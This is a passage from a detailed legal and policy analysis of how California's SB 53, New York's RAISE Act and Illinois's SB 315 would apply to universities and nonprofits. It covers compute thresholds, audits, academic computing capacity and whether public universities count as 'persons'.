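SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier versions would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power on 5 September.

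The review could reduce universities' duties without creating an explicit exemption. The department must aim for a definition of frontier developer that covers developers "themselves at the frontier" of AI development. If the largest companies were using 10^27 operations or more, a university that had used 1.1 × 10^26 might no longer fit that description, and the department could recommend a higher threshold. It must also aim to include "well-resourced" developers in the stricter tier, and could propose measuring their AI spending instead of their total revenue.

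Federal law could push the department in the same direction. The department must align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law, as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's test based on AI spending and left SB 53 in force, the department would have a strong reason to recommend a similar test, which could move some large universities to the basic tier.

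An exemption like New York's would fit less well with the department's instructions to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. Outsiders can look up a university's accreditation but cannot easily check whether a project is academic research, and a university may not know before training whether it will later sell the model. Total revenue is easier to check, at least for organizations that publish their accounts.

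The review could also lead to more duties for universities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. It expected that the department could recommend criteria based on what a model can do. If the legislature adopted such a criterion in place of the 10^26-operation threshold, the law could cover university models trained with far less computing.

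## Illinois's 2026 law and bills in other states

Illinois legislators could draw on both California's and New York's laws when they wrote SB 315, but they left out New York's academic exemption. In Illinois, a private university that trains a frontier model has the same duties as a company with the same revenue, including a yearly outside audit that neither California nor New York requires. The act's only provision for research is one word in its definition of "deploy".

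The bill passed quickly once it had substantive text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "BUSINESS-TECH". Senator Mary Edly-Allen supplied the text through four floor amendments, the first filed on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Universities had about two weeks to ask for changes to this text, although Edly-Allen's similar SB 3312 had been public since February.

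### No exemption in the enacted text

KPMG's August 2026 comparison of the three laws marks an exclusion for universities only in New York, and the enacted Illinois text confirms that Illinois has none. The sections that create duties don't mention universities, nonprofits or non-commercial work. New York's exemption has its own section, but the closing sections of the Illinois act contain nothing similar. They amend the state's public records and whistleblower laws, keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it, and set the effective date.

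Northwestern University and the University of Chicago are private, so both are clearly "persons" under the act. It is less clear whether the University of Illinois, the state's largest public university, is one, because the act's definition leaves the same doubt about public universities as New York's. If a court ruled that the University of Illinois is not a "person", it would have none of the duties that Northwestern has, for a reason unrelated to research.

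Illinois also left some doubt about whether its law covers laboratories that only fine-tune models. SB 3312 had used California's wording, which covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. SB 315 instead covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and that definition counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning.

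Suppose a Northwestern laboratory downloads a model that a company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22, at a cost of about $5,600 on the chip in the earlier examples. The state could argue that the laboratory has trained a model whose total computing exceeds the threshold, which would make Northwestern a large frontier developer. Under the better reading, only the computing the laboratory used counts, because otherwise every hobbyist who adapted the model would be a frontier developer too. Still, a small change of wording makes the university's position less certain than it would have been under SB 3312.

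### What the word "researching" changes

Under SB 315, a developer does not deploy a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for the primary purpose of researching, developing, or evaluating" it. The California and New York laws do not include the word "researching". The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3312 did not include it either, so the word was added in spring 2026.

An AI company might give a University of Chicago laboratory access to an unreleased frontier model so that the laboratory can study how the model stores facts. In Illinois this is plainly research on the model, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report first, though it might have to in California. The difference could matter to a company that would rather not announce an unfinished product, because the report must include the model's release date.

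The exclusion probably would not cover chemists at the same university who used the model to search for catalysts. "The frontier model" is the object of all three verbs, so the research has to be about the model. New York's exemption is similarly limited to research "regarding artificial intelligence models".

The word protects an activity regardless of who carries it out, so the company could share its model with a rival's research team on the same terms. A public launch should not qualify as research, because most people would be using the model for their own purposes rather than studying it. The company might still try to describe the launch that way, much as OpenAI called the first version of ChatGPT a "research preview" in 2022.

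A company that shares a model for research must still report critical safety incidents, and if it is a large frontier developer, its frontier AI framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but this requirement does not cover lending the model to a laboratory. The laboratory itself has no duties under the act as long as it only studies the model.

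### A university that releases its weights to everyone

If Northwestern trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and posted the weights on a public website, this would almost certainly count as deployment, even with "researching" in the definition, because anyone could use the model for anything. The same would be true in California. Northwestern would have a better case if it gave the weights only to scientists who applied for them and agreed in writing to study the model.

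Northwestern would have to publish a transparency report by the day it publicly released the weights. Its revenue is well over $500 million, so the report would have to include summaries of its risk assessments, in a machine-readable format.

For a release in 2027, the summaries must describe assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework duty does not begin until 2028. If Northwestern released the model in June 2027 without having written a framework, it might have nothing to summarize.

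Northwestern would still have to report critical safety incidents after the release, including a deadly attack by a stranger who had downloaded a copy. The usual deadline in the enacted Illinois text is 72 hours. CSIS instead gives 15 days, the figure in SB 3312.

### The yearly audit

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well the developer's internal controls work, but does not have to test the model.

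This duty would apply even if a university never let anyone else use its model. Suppose the University of Chicago began training a frontier model on 1 March 2029, purely for research. It would become a large frontier developer that day, because the definition includes anyone who starts a training run. It would need a framework immediately, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later, possibly before the model was finished.

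The university would have to give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It could require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If it failed to have the audit done, it could face the act's civil penalties.

A university could find it harder than a company to hire an independent auditor. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and universities often own shares in companies that their professors founded. If the University of Chicago held a stake in an AI safety start-up run by its own faculty, it could not hire that start-up as its auditor. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and there may not be many such firms by 2028.

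The audits might also never end. The act applies to a person who "trains" a frontier model, whereas SB 3312 used "has trained". A university that trained one model and then stopped could argue that it was no longer a developer. A court would probably reject this, because a company could argue the same whenever it paused between training runs. The university would then need an audit every year for a single old research model, and would have to keep each unredacted report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. If it had posted the weights, copies could stay in circulation indefinitely.

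Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the act. If the agency spent $3 million a year and divided the cost equally among six developers, a university among them would owe $500,000. The statement must list the owners of a private or publicly traded company, which makes little sense for a nonprofit university with no owners.

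An audit could still be useful, because the university would hold a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and an outside auditor might notice weak security that its staff had missed. But the act has no lighter audit requirement for a developer with one unreleased model.

### The Illinois bills that did not pass

Three other Illinois bills would have treated universities differently than SB 315 does, though none would have exempted them. The table describes HB 3506 as introduced, before a House committee amended it.

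| Bill | Developers covered | Yearly outside audit | Sharing that does not count as deployment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 (2025) | Compute cost of at least $100 million for one model | Every developer | What development and evaluation reasonably require | Stalled in the House, April 2025 |
| SB 3312 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Development and evaluation | Stalled in the Senate, May 2026 |
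| SB 3444 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations, or a compute cost above $100 million | None | Term not used in this way | Stalled in the Senate, May 2026 |
| SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 3312 | Large frontier developers | Research, development and evaluation | Enacted |

HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have burdened small nonprofits the most. It had no revenue test and calculated compute cost at market prices, so an institute with $40 million in revenue and a large donation of computing power could have had to publish a safety protocol, release a risk report every 90 days and undergo a yearly audit. The bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of its model, so the institute would have been deploying its model when its chemists used it to search for catalysts.

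HB 3506 did offer scientists an argument to use in court. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk, and the bill's findings listed easier safety research as an important benefit. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) records a vote of 7 to 4 in favor on 20 March. Three weeks later the bill went back to the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), and it has not moved since.

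SB 3312 followed California's SB 53 so closely that one clause still referred to incident reports "to the State of California". It also copied California's plan for public computing. A consortium would have designed ILCompute, a state-owned cloud platform, and tried to place it within the University of Illinois. Academic institutions and national laboratories would have held four of the consortium's 16 seats. The consortium would only have had to deliver a plan, due by January 2028 and subject to funding.

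ILCompute, the platform proposed in SB 3312, would have helped universities obtain computing without changing their duties. New York exempts Empire AI, but SB 3312 did not exempt ILCompute or the researchers who used it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. SB 315 included most of SB 3312's safety rules but not ILCompute.

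Illinois also dropped SB 3312's yearly review of the law's definitions, which would have required a state agency to consider academics' views. Under SB 315, the emergency management agency may recommend changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2029. That gives universities a weaker and later opportunity to seek relief than they have in California.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, took the opposite approach from an exemption by offering developers limited liability in return for disclosure. A qualifying developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer generally had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report. Alternatively, it could have accepted the European Union's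 safety requirements or agreed to let a federal agency test its models.

The shield covered any "person or organization" that trained a frontier model, so the University of Illinois could have relied on it as easily as OpenAI. If a university had published a protocol, followed it and released a model that later helped terrorists kill 200 people, the victims' families could not have recovered damages from the university for carelessness. If the attack had injured or killed only 20 people, the shield would not have applied and the families could have sued. It is hard to defend a law that protects developers, whether universities or companies, from liability only for the largest disasters.

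SB 3444 would have let a university choose whether to disclose, and protected it from ruinous lawsuits if it did. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on the same day as SB 3312 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). All three bills will expire when the current legislature's term ends in January 2027.

### Frontier bills in five other states

Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have also considered frontier AI bills, but none had become law by July 2026. That month, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described Illinois as the third state to impose frontier AI duties. CSIS compared the Michigan and Massachusetts bills as they stood in June.

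| Bill | Status | Developers covered, according to CSIS | Academic exemption, according to CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Early stage in June 2026 | More than $5 million in computing for a model, and more than $100 million for all models over 12 months | None mentioned |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Early stage in June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None mentioned |
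| Utah HB 286 | Not enacted in the 2026 session | Not compared | Not compared |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Not enacted in the 2026 session | Not compared | Not compared |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Not enacted in the 2026 session | Not compared | Not compared |

The entries for Michigan and Massachusetts are weak evidence that those bills lack an exemption, because CSIS describes coverage by computing, cost and revenue, and leaves New York's exemption out of that description too.

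Michigan's bill could cover universities that the enacted laws do not, because it counts a developer's total spending over a year and does not require any model to pass 10^26 operations. If laboratories across a large university trained 20 models in one year, each with $6 million of computing, the $120 million total would bring the university under the bill. At $2 an hour, each model would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so the university would have no duties in those states. Like SB 315, Michigan's bill requires outside audits, although CSIS thinks legislators may remove them.

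The Massachusetts bill could matter more in practice, because Harvard and MIT both have well over $500 million in revenue. If either trained a frontier model, it would meet the test that CSIS describes and would need an exemption to avoid the strictest duties. The bill leaves outside audits optional.

### Whether other states have copied New York's exemption

No other state has enacted New York's academic exemption. Illinois is the best evidence that leaving it out was a choice, because its drafters knew New York's law well and must have seen the exemption there. Between SB 3312 in February and SB 315 in May, they replaced California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72 hours and adopted New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations. They also took New York's rules on disclosure statements and shared costs, including the undefined term "large frontier model".

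Illinois lawmakers may have thought that the word "researching" was enough, or that no Illinois university was likely to train a frontier model. Illinois also had no equivalent of Empire AI to protect, only the ILCompute proposal.

A pending or failed bill may still have copied New York's exemption. LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025) lists among similar bills an SF4509 with "RAISE Act" in its title, which appears from its number to be a Minnesota Senate bill. If its sponsors copied New York's text along with the name, they would have copied the exemption too.

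*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as building on the other two to create a national standard led by the states. As long as no other state has a similar exemption, New York's protects universities less than it appears to. Suppose Columbia posted the weights of a frontier model as part of its AI research. It would have no duties in New York, but people in Chicago could download the model, so Illinois could treat Columbia as having deployed it there. Columbia would then need a transparency report and, from 2028, a framework and a yearly audit.

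## Whether universities and nonprofits can train a frontier model

No university or independent nonprofit appears to have trained a frontier model. The largest university-led training run with published figures used about a sixteenth of 10^26 operations, so New York's academic exemption probably doesn't apply to anyone yet. That could change within a few years. At least one American academic supercomputer is now fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in under a year, but only if no other project used it.

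### What 10^26 operations cost

The earlier examples assumed a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the top rated speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and 4 × 10^14 operations a second is a good sustained speed for an H100. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. A university with 1,000 of these chips would need about eight years.

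Newer chips reduce the time more than the cost. Nvidia rates its Blackwell-generation B200 at a little over 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At about 40 percent of that speed, or 9 × 10^14, the run takes 31 million chip-hours, or three and a half years on 1,000 chips. The run costs $123 million if a B200 rents for $4 an hour, and $93 million at $3. Both rents are assumptions, since prices vary widely with contract length.

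Developers can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model. This could at best double the speed and halve the cost, to about $62 million at $4 an hour. The state laws count operations the same way whatever their precision, so 8-bit training could lower the cost of reaching the threshold.

These figures cover one successful run and leave out failed attempts, smaller experiments, data and salaries. They are still very large for a university. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey of American computing departments that grant doctorates, in which a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million a year on research. A $123 million run would use up that department's entire research spending for nearly three years.

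### Empire AI

Empire AI, a nonprofit consortium that New York's law exempts by name, has far too few chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Its *Who We Are* page lists ten members: Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the state and city university systems, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the University of Rochester, Rochester Institute of Technology, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and the Flatiron Institute. *Empire AI comes online* (Dinki, 2024) reports that the board includes representatives of the state and six of the universities. Empire AI's public and private funding exceeds $500 million, of which the state is providing up to $340 million for capital costs, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ.

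The consortium has two computers in Buffalo, Alpha and Beta. According to *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers, Alpha has 192 chips, a mix of H100s and slightly newer H200s, and Beta has 288 B200s. If both machines did nothing else, they would take more than nine years to perform 10^26 operations.

More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it came fully online in August 2026, according to *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026), an article in UBNow, the University at Buffalo's news service. Columbia's guide says each institution in the consortium receives 700,000 "service units" a year, and an hour on one Beta chip uses two. If Columbia put its entire share into one model, it would get about 1.1 × 10^24 operations a year and need 88 years to reach the threshold. A single Columbia project can initially request only 2,000 units, enough for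 about 3 × 10^21 operations.

The consortium broke ground on a permanent home for its third system, Gamma, on 19 November 2026. It should be working in late summer 2028, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). In August, the university still expected the building to be complete by the end of 2027.

Gamma's size is uncertain. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a report for the supporters' group Friends of Empire AI, projects that it will be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta. At exactly five times their combined speed, Gamma would have to run continuously for almost two years to reach 10^26 operations.

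The building could hold more chips. Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026) reports a design capacity of up to 15 megawatts. If each Blackwell chip and its supporting equipment drew two kilowatts, that would power about 7,500 chips, which could finish the run in six months. But Beta cost $40 million, or about $139,000 per B200 chip including storage and networking. At that price, filling the building would cost about $1 billion, twice the consortium's total funding, so Gamma will probably open with much of its power unused.

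In July 2026, Governor Hochul paused discretionary state permits for new hyperscale data centers, but her order exempted Empire AI and academic research at accredited colleges and universities, much as the RAISE Act does.

### CalCompute

California's counterpart is still a plan. SB 53 calls for a state-owned cloud platform with staff to run it and train researchers. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says these provisions take effect only when the legislature appropriates money. Until then, the state cannot form the consortium that would design the platform.

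The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. It must estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain and suggest ways to pay for it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, shows the deadline but no filing date. An outside group has sought donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report on its own, which suggests that official work may not be far along. Even if the report is on time, the legislature would still have to fund CalCompute, so it is unlikely to help anyone train a frontier model this decade.

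### Federal research computing

The main federal program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing computers, many of them funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's computers had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. But AI projects could use the machines only part of the time. Together, these projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the threshold.

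Most of that capacity came from Summit, an older supercomputer that was due to retire in October 2024. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists about 1,360 H100-class chips across five computing centers. Together they would need nearly six years to reach 10^26 operations, and chips in different states are hard to combine in one training run. Gifts from companies have been useful but small compared with what a frontier model requires. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million H100-hours, while a frontier model needs 69 million.

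By comparison, Meta said it would buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to CSET. At the speed assumed here, that many chips together could perform 10^26 operations in just over eight days.

NAIRR is becoming a permanent service, but the change by itself adds little computing power. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the funding call, says the award pays for management and coordination and cannot be used to buy infrastructure.

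Horizon, a new supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, is much closer to the necessary scale. It is part of an NSF facility that represents an investment of more than $400 million. *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), from the university's computing center, TACC, reports that 4,000 of Horizon's Blackwell chips were operational by July 2026. This makes it hard to accept Governor Hochul's description of Beta, which has 288 chips, as the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country.

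Horizon could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 months, or perhaps half that time using 8-bit arithmetic. But the NSF built it for many kinds of science, including earthquake forecasting and the study of galaxies, and would have to turn away most of the scientists who use it for such work during that time.

The table assumes that each H100-class chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that each Blackwell chip performs 9 × 10^14, and that one training run uses the whole system.

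| System | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, Alpha and Beta | 192 H100-class and 288 Blackwell | 9.4 years |
| Empire AI, Gamma (planned for 2028) | Number not announced; at least 5 times Alpha and Beta | At most 1.9 years |
| NAIRR, September 2025 | About 1,360 H100-class, at five sites | 5.8 years |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 Blackwell | 11 months |
| CalCompute | None | Not possible |

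### The largest non-commercial training runs

Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of training data, but not the number of operations used to train it. A good standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model's weights.

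| Model | Developer | Parameters and training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/16 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded body in Abu Dhabi | 180 billion; 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1/26 |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Open project led from Stanford | 32 billion; about 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/81 |
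| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion; up to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/87 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion; up to 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 1/90 |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international research project using a French public supercomputer | 176 billion; 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/259 |

These estimates cover the main training but not most later fine-tuning, which would be unlikely to close gaps this large. State-backed laboratories in China may have trained bigger models without publishing the figures. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, but OpenAI is not on the list because the organization that trains and sells its models is a business.

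The Swiss run was the largest partly because Switzerland gives its universities an unusual amount of computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) mentions a national plan to provide them with 10,000 H100-class chips. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months if researchers used them for nothing else, so the Swiss universities, like Texas, are limited more by time on the chips than by the number of chips.

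The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is the US nonprofit most likely to train a frontier model. It publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, names only three other developers that do so: EleutherAI, the Marin project and the company Hugging Face.

Ai2 has money for more ambitious work. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes a combined $152 million award from the NSF and Nvidia in August 2025 to build open models for science. Ai2 has since brought the project's first Blackwell Ultra systems online. If it could spend the whole award on Blackwell chips at $4 an hour, it would get 38 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the award has to support a series of models and the people who build them, so it would be unwise for Ai2 to spend it all on one training run.

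Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five models meant for low-compute research on how language models learn. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's 32 billion. In October, however, Ai2 released software for training large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It may therefore be preparing a bigger model. Such a model could have hundreds of billions of parameters and still fall well below the threshold, because the estimate counts only the parameters used for each token.

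None of the developers in the table is a New York university, so New York's academic exemption would not cover any of them if they trained a frontier model.

### The computing that academics can use

An ordinary university laboratory has far less computing power than training a frontier model requires. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Only 10 percent had access to H100s. Four A100s, the generation before the H100, running for a week at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations, or 1/330,000 of the threshold.

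The survey is small, and the researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth and on social media, so its percentages are rough. It is also more than two years old, but Allen and Taufer still cited figures matching it in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has produced a better one. Even so, academic budgets would have to be thousands of times larger than the survey indicates for an ordinary laboratory to come near 10^26 operations.

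Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academics can train more than they assume. They tested combinations of efficiency methods and found that a billion-parameter model, which had originally taken 64 chips three days to train, could be trained on four A100s in 18 days. That model is many thousands of times below the legal threshold. Only 17 percent of respondents said they trained language or other models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Most used their chips to run, fine-tune or analyze models, or to train small ones. An ordinary laboratory is most likely to handle a model above the threshold when fine-tuning, which raises the separate question of whose computing counts toward the threshold.

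Larger shared computers do not change this picture much. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which examined more than 50 leading institutions, found that university systems were under-resourced compared with those of national laboratories and industry. Access to the national systems is also uneven. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which found that none of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from academia.

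Researchers may not want to train frontier models anyway. A professor with $100 million could reasonably prefer a thousand smaller experiments to one enormous model. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did find that papers using more computing tended to receive more citations, but the computing may not have caused the citations, since well-funded groups have other advantages. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, reached the conclusion in its title.

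### When a non-commercial developer could cross the line

Falling costs will eventually make 10^26 operations affordable, but the date depends mostly on how much someone is willing to spend. The next table starts from the December 2026 Blackwell costs of $123 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $62 million in 8-bit. It assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, roughly the long-run trend for AI chips.

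| Budget for the final training run | Affordable in 16-bit arithmetic | Affordable in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Late 2027 | Already |
| $40 million | 2031 | 2028 |
| $10 million | 2036 | 2033 |

The middle row is the most realistic for an organization like Ai2, which might put a quarter of a large award into one model. The 8-bit dates are optimistic because they assume a full doubling of speed. A chip shortage could delay all of these dates, and better use of the hardware could bring them forward.

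Extrapolating from past large public runs gives an even wider range. Apertus used 16 times as many operations as BLOOM had three years earlier, and another 16-fold increase at the same pace would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in late 2028. But most of that growth came by 2023, when Falcon 180B was released. If the largest public runs grow only as fast as they did between Falcon and Apertus, about 29 percent a year, they will not reach the threshold until about 2036.

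It therefore seems plausible that a non-commercial developer will train a frontier model around 2030, most likely a national project or a well-funded nonprofit. A New York university would probably take longer without help, because hundreds of projects will compete for time even on Gamma. If a company donated 31 million Blackwell hours to Columbia, however, the university would immediately be able to train a frontier model, whatever its own budget.

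Funding agencies could also concentrate their money. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025 while its total funding held steady, and they see a shift toward fewer, larger projects. A single national training run would fit that pattern, though it would be politically difficult if it displaced other science on a machine like Horizon.

Better training methods could help keep universities and nonprofits below the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations, because they let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Ai2's *OLMo 2* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks, with little more than one percent of the computing that would make it a frontier model. VentureBeat reported Ai2's claim that Olmo 3 outperformed Apertus, which used nearly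 six times as many operations, but Ai2 gave no benchmark figures for that comparison. If such gains continue, universities may be able to build the models they need for research without reaching the threshold, and so without needing an exemption.

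## How the laws would treat the same training run by different institutions

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the legal threshold, and releases the weights publicly. Its duties under the three state laws would depend heavily on what kind of institution it is. If the developer were Columbia, it would have no duties under New York's law but the full set under Illinois's. A start-up selling access to Columbia's model might have no duties under any of the three laws.

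In the table's scenario, the release happens in mid-2028, when Illinois's framework and audit rules will be in force, and people in all three states download the model. The universities are doing academic research on AI models, and the release is part of that research. "All duties" means those of a large frontier developer. "Basic duties" means a short transparency report, incident reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk, plus whistleblower rules in California and Illinois.

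| Developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (2026) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, a private university in New York | All duties | None | All duties, including a yearly audit |
| Stanford, a private university elsewhere | All duties | All duties | All duties, including a yearly audit |
| University of California | Probably all duties except the whistleblower rules | Probably none | Probably none |
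| State University of New York (SUNY) | Uncertain | None | Probably none |
| Independent nonprofit laboratory with $40 million in revenue | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Columbia and a company, training jointly | Depends on how much computing each partner used | Company or partnership covered, Columbia exempt | Both partners covered |
| Professors' start-up that licenses Columbia's model | None | None | None |

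### What New York's exemption would save Columbia

Columbia would still need a framework for California and Illinois, and an auditor for Illinois. The framework would probably have met New York's requirements too, since all three laws require it to cover the same ten topics. New York's exemption would therefore mainly save Columbia from filing a disclosure statement every two years, paying a share of the oversight office's costs, and submitting another set of incident reports and risk summaries.

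The exemption would help Columbia more if it never released the model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's law, unlike New York's, is not explicitly limited to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. But California courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside California. If Columbia kept the model on machines in Manhattan, New York's law would probably be the only one of the three that could apply, and Columbia would be exempt from it.

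### Stanford's revenue and a nonprofit laboratory's

Stanford's 2024–25 budget projected about $9.7 billion in revenue, excluding its hospitals. That is more than 19 times the $500 million threshold, so no plausible reading of "gross revenue" would put Stanford below it. Research grants and contracts alone bring Stanford more than $500 million a year. Columbia's operating revenue was about $6.6 billion in fiscal year 2024, about 13 times the threshold.

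The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is much smaller than Stanford. Even if it counted its entire $152 million award for open science models in one year, it would need another $348 million to reach the threshold. Ai2 would have only the basic duties in all three states unless an organization with far more revenue controlled it. Stanford would need a framework for an identical model, even though training AI models is Ai2's main work and only a small part of Stanford's.

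The revenue test also treats gifts and investments differently. A nonprofit that receives a $600 million donation usually has to record it as revenue, so the gift could put the nonprofit in the stricter tier the following year. A start-up that raises $600 million by selling shares does not record the money as revenue, so it could spend it all on training and still have only the basic duties.

### Whether a state university is a "person"

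Only a "person" can be a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's text defines the word with a list of private-sounding bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly used almost the same list. The University of California, SUNY and the University of Illinois are governmental, so they count as persons only if an earlier term in the list, such as "corporation", covers them.

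Because of the word "other", "corporation" is better read as meaning a private corporation. It therefore does not include a university just because a state constitution or statute made its governing board a corporation.

*Stone v. Alameda Health System*, a California Supreme Court decision written by Justice Corrigan (2024), supports this approach. Two hospital workers had sued a public hospital authority over missed meal and rest breaks. The labor rules applied to a "person", and the Labor Code's definition listed associations, organizations, partnerships and corporations, among others. The court held that the rules did not cover the authority. It considered the listed words typical of private bodies, even though "corporation" was among them, and noted that a definition using "means" is more restrictive than one using "includes".

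New York's and Illinois's definitions also use "means", and they add "nongovernmental". But the case does not bind courts in either state, and Corrigan also relied on the history of California's labor rules.

New York's attorney general could argue that the drafters thought the law covered public bodies, because it exempts Empire AI's institute, which the state owns. That exemption would be unnecessary if state bodies were already outside the definition of a person, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. But drafters often add exemptions as a precaution, and this one is weak evidence against the plain meaning of "nongovernmental". The same argument can't be made in Illinois because its law has no such exemption.

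No court or agency appears to have ruled on any of these definitions, so this interpretation is based only on the text of the laws. A public university planning a frontier model would be wise to ask the state for written guidance before relying on that interpretation.

#### The University of California's constitutional status

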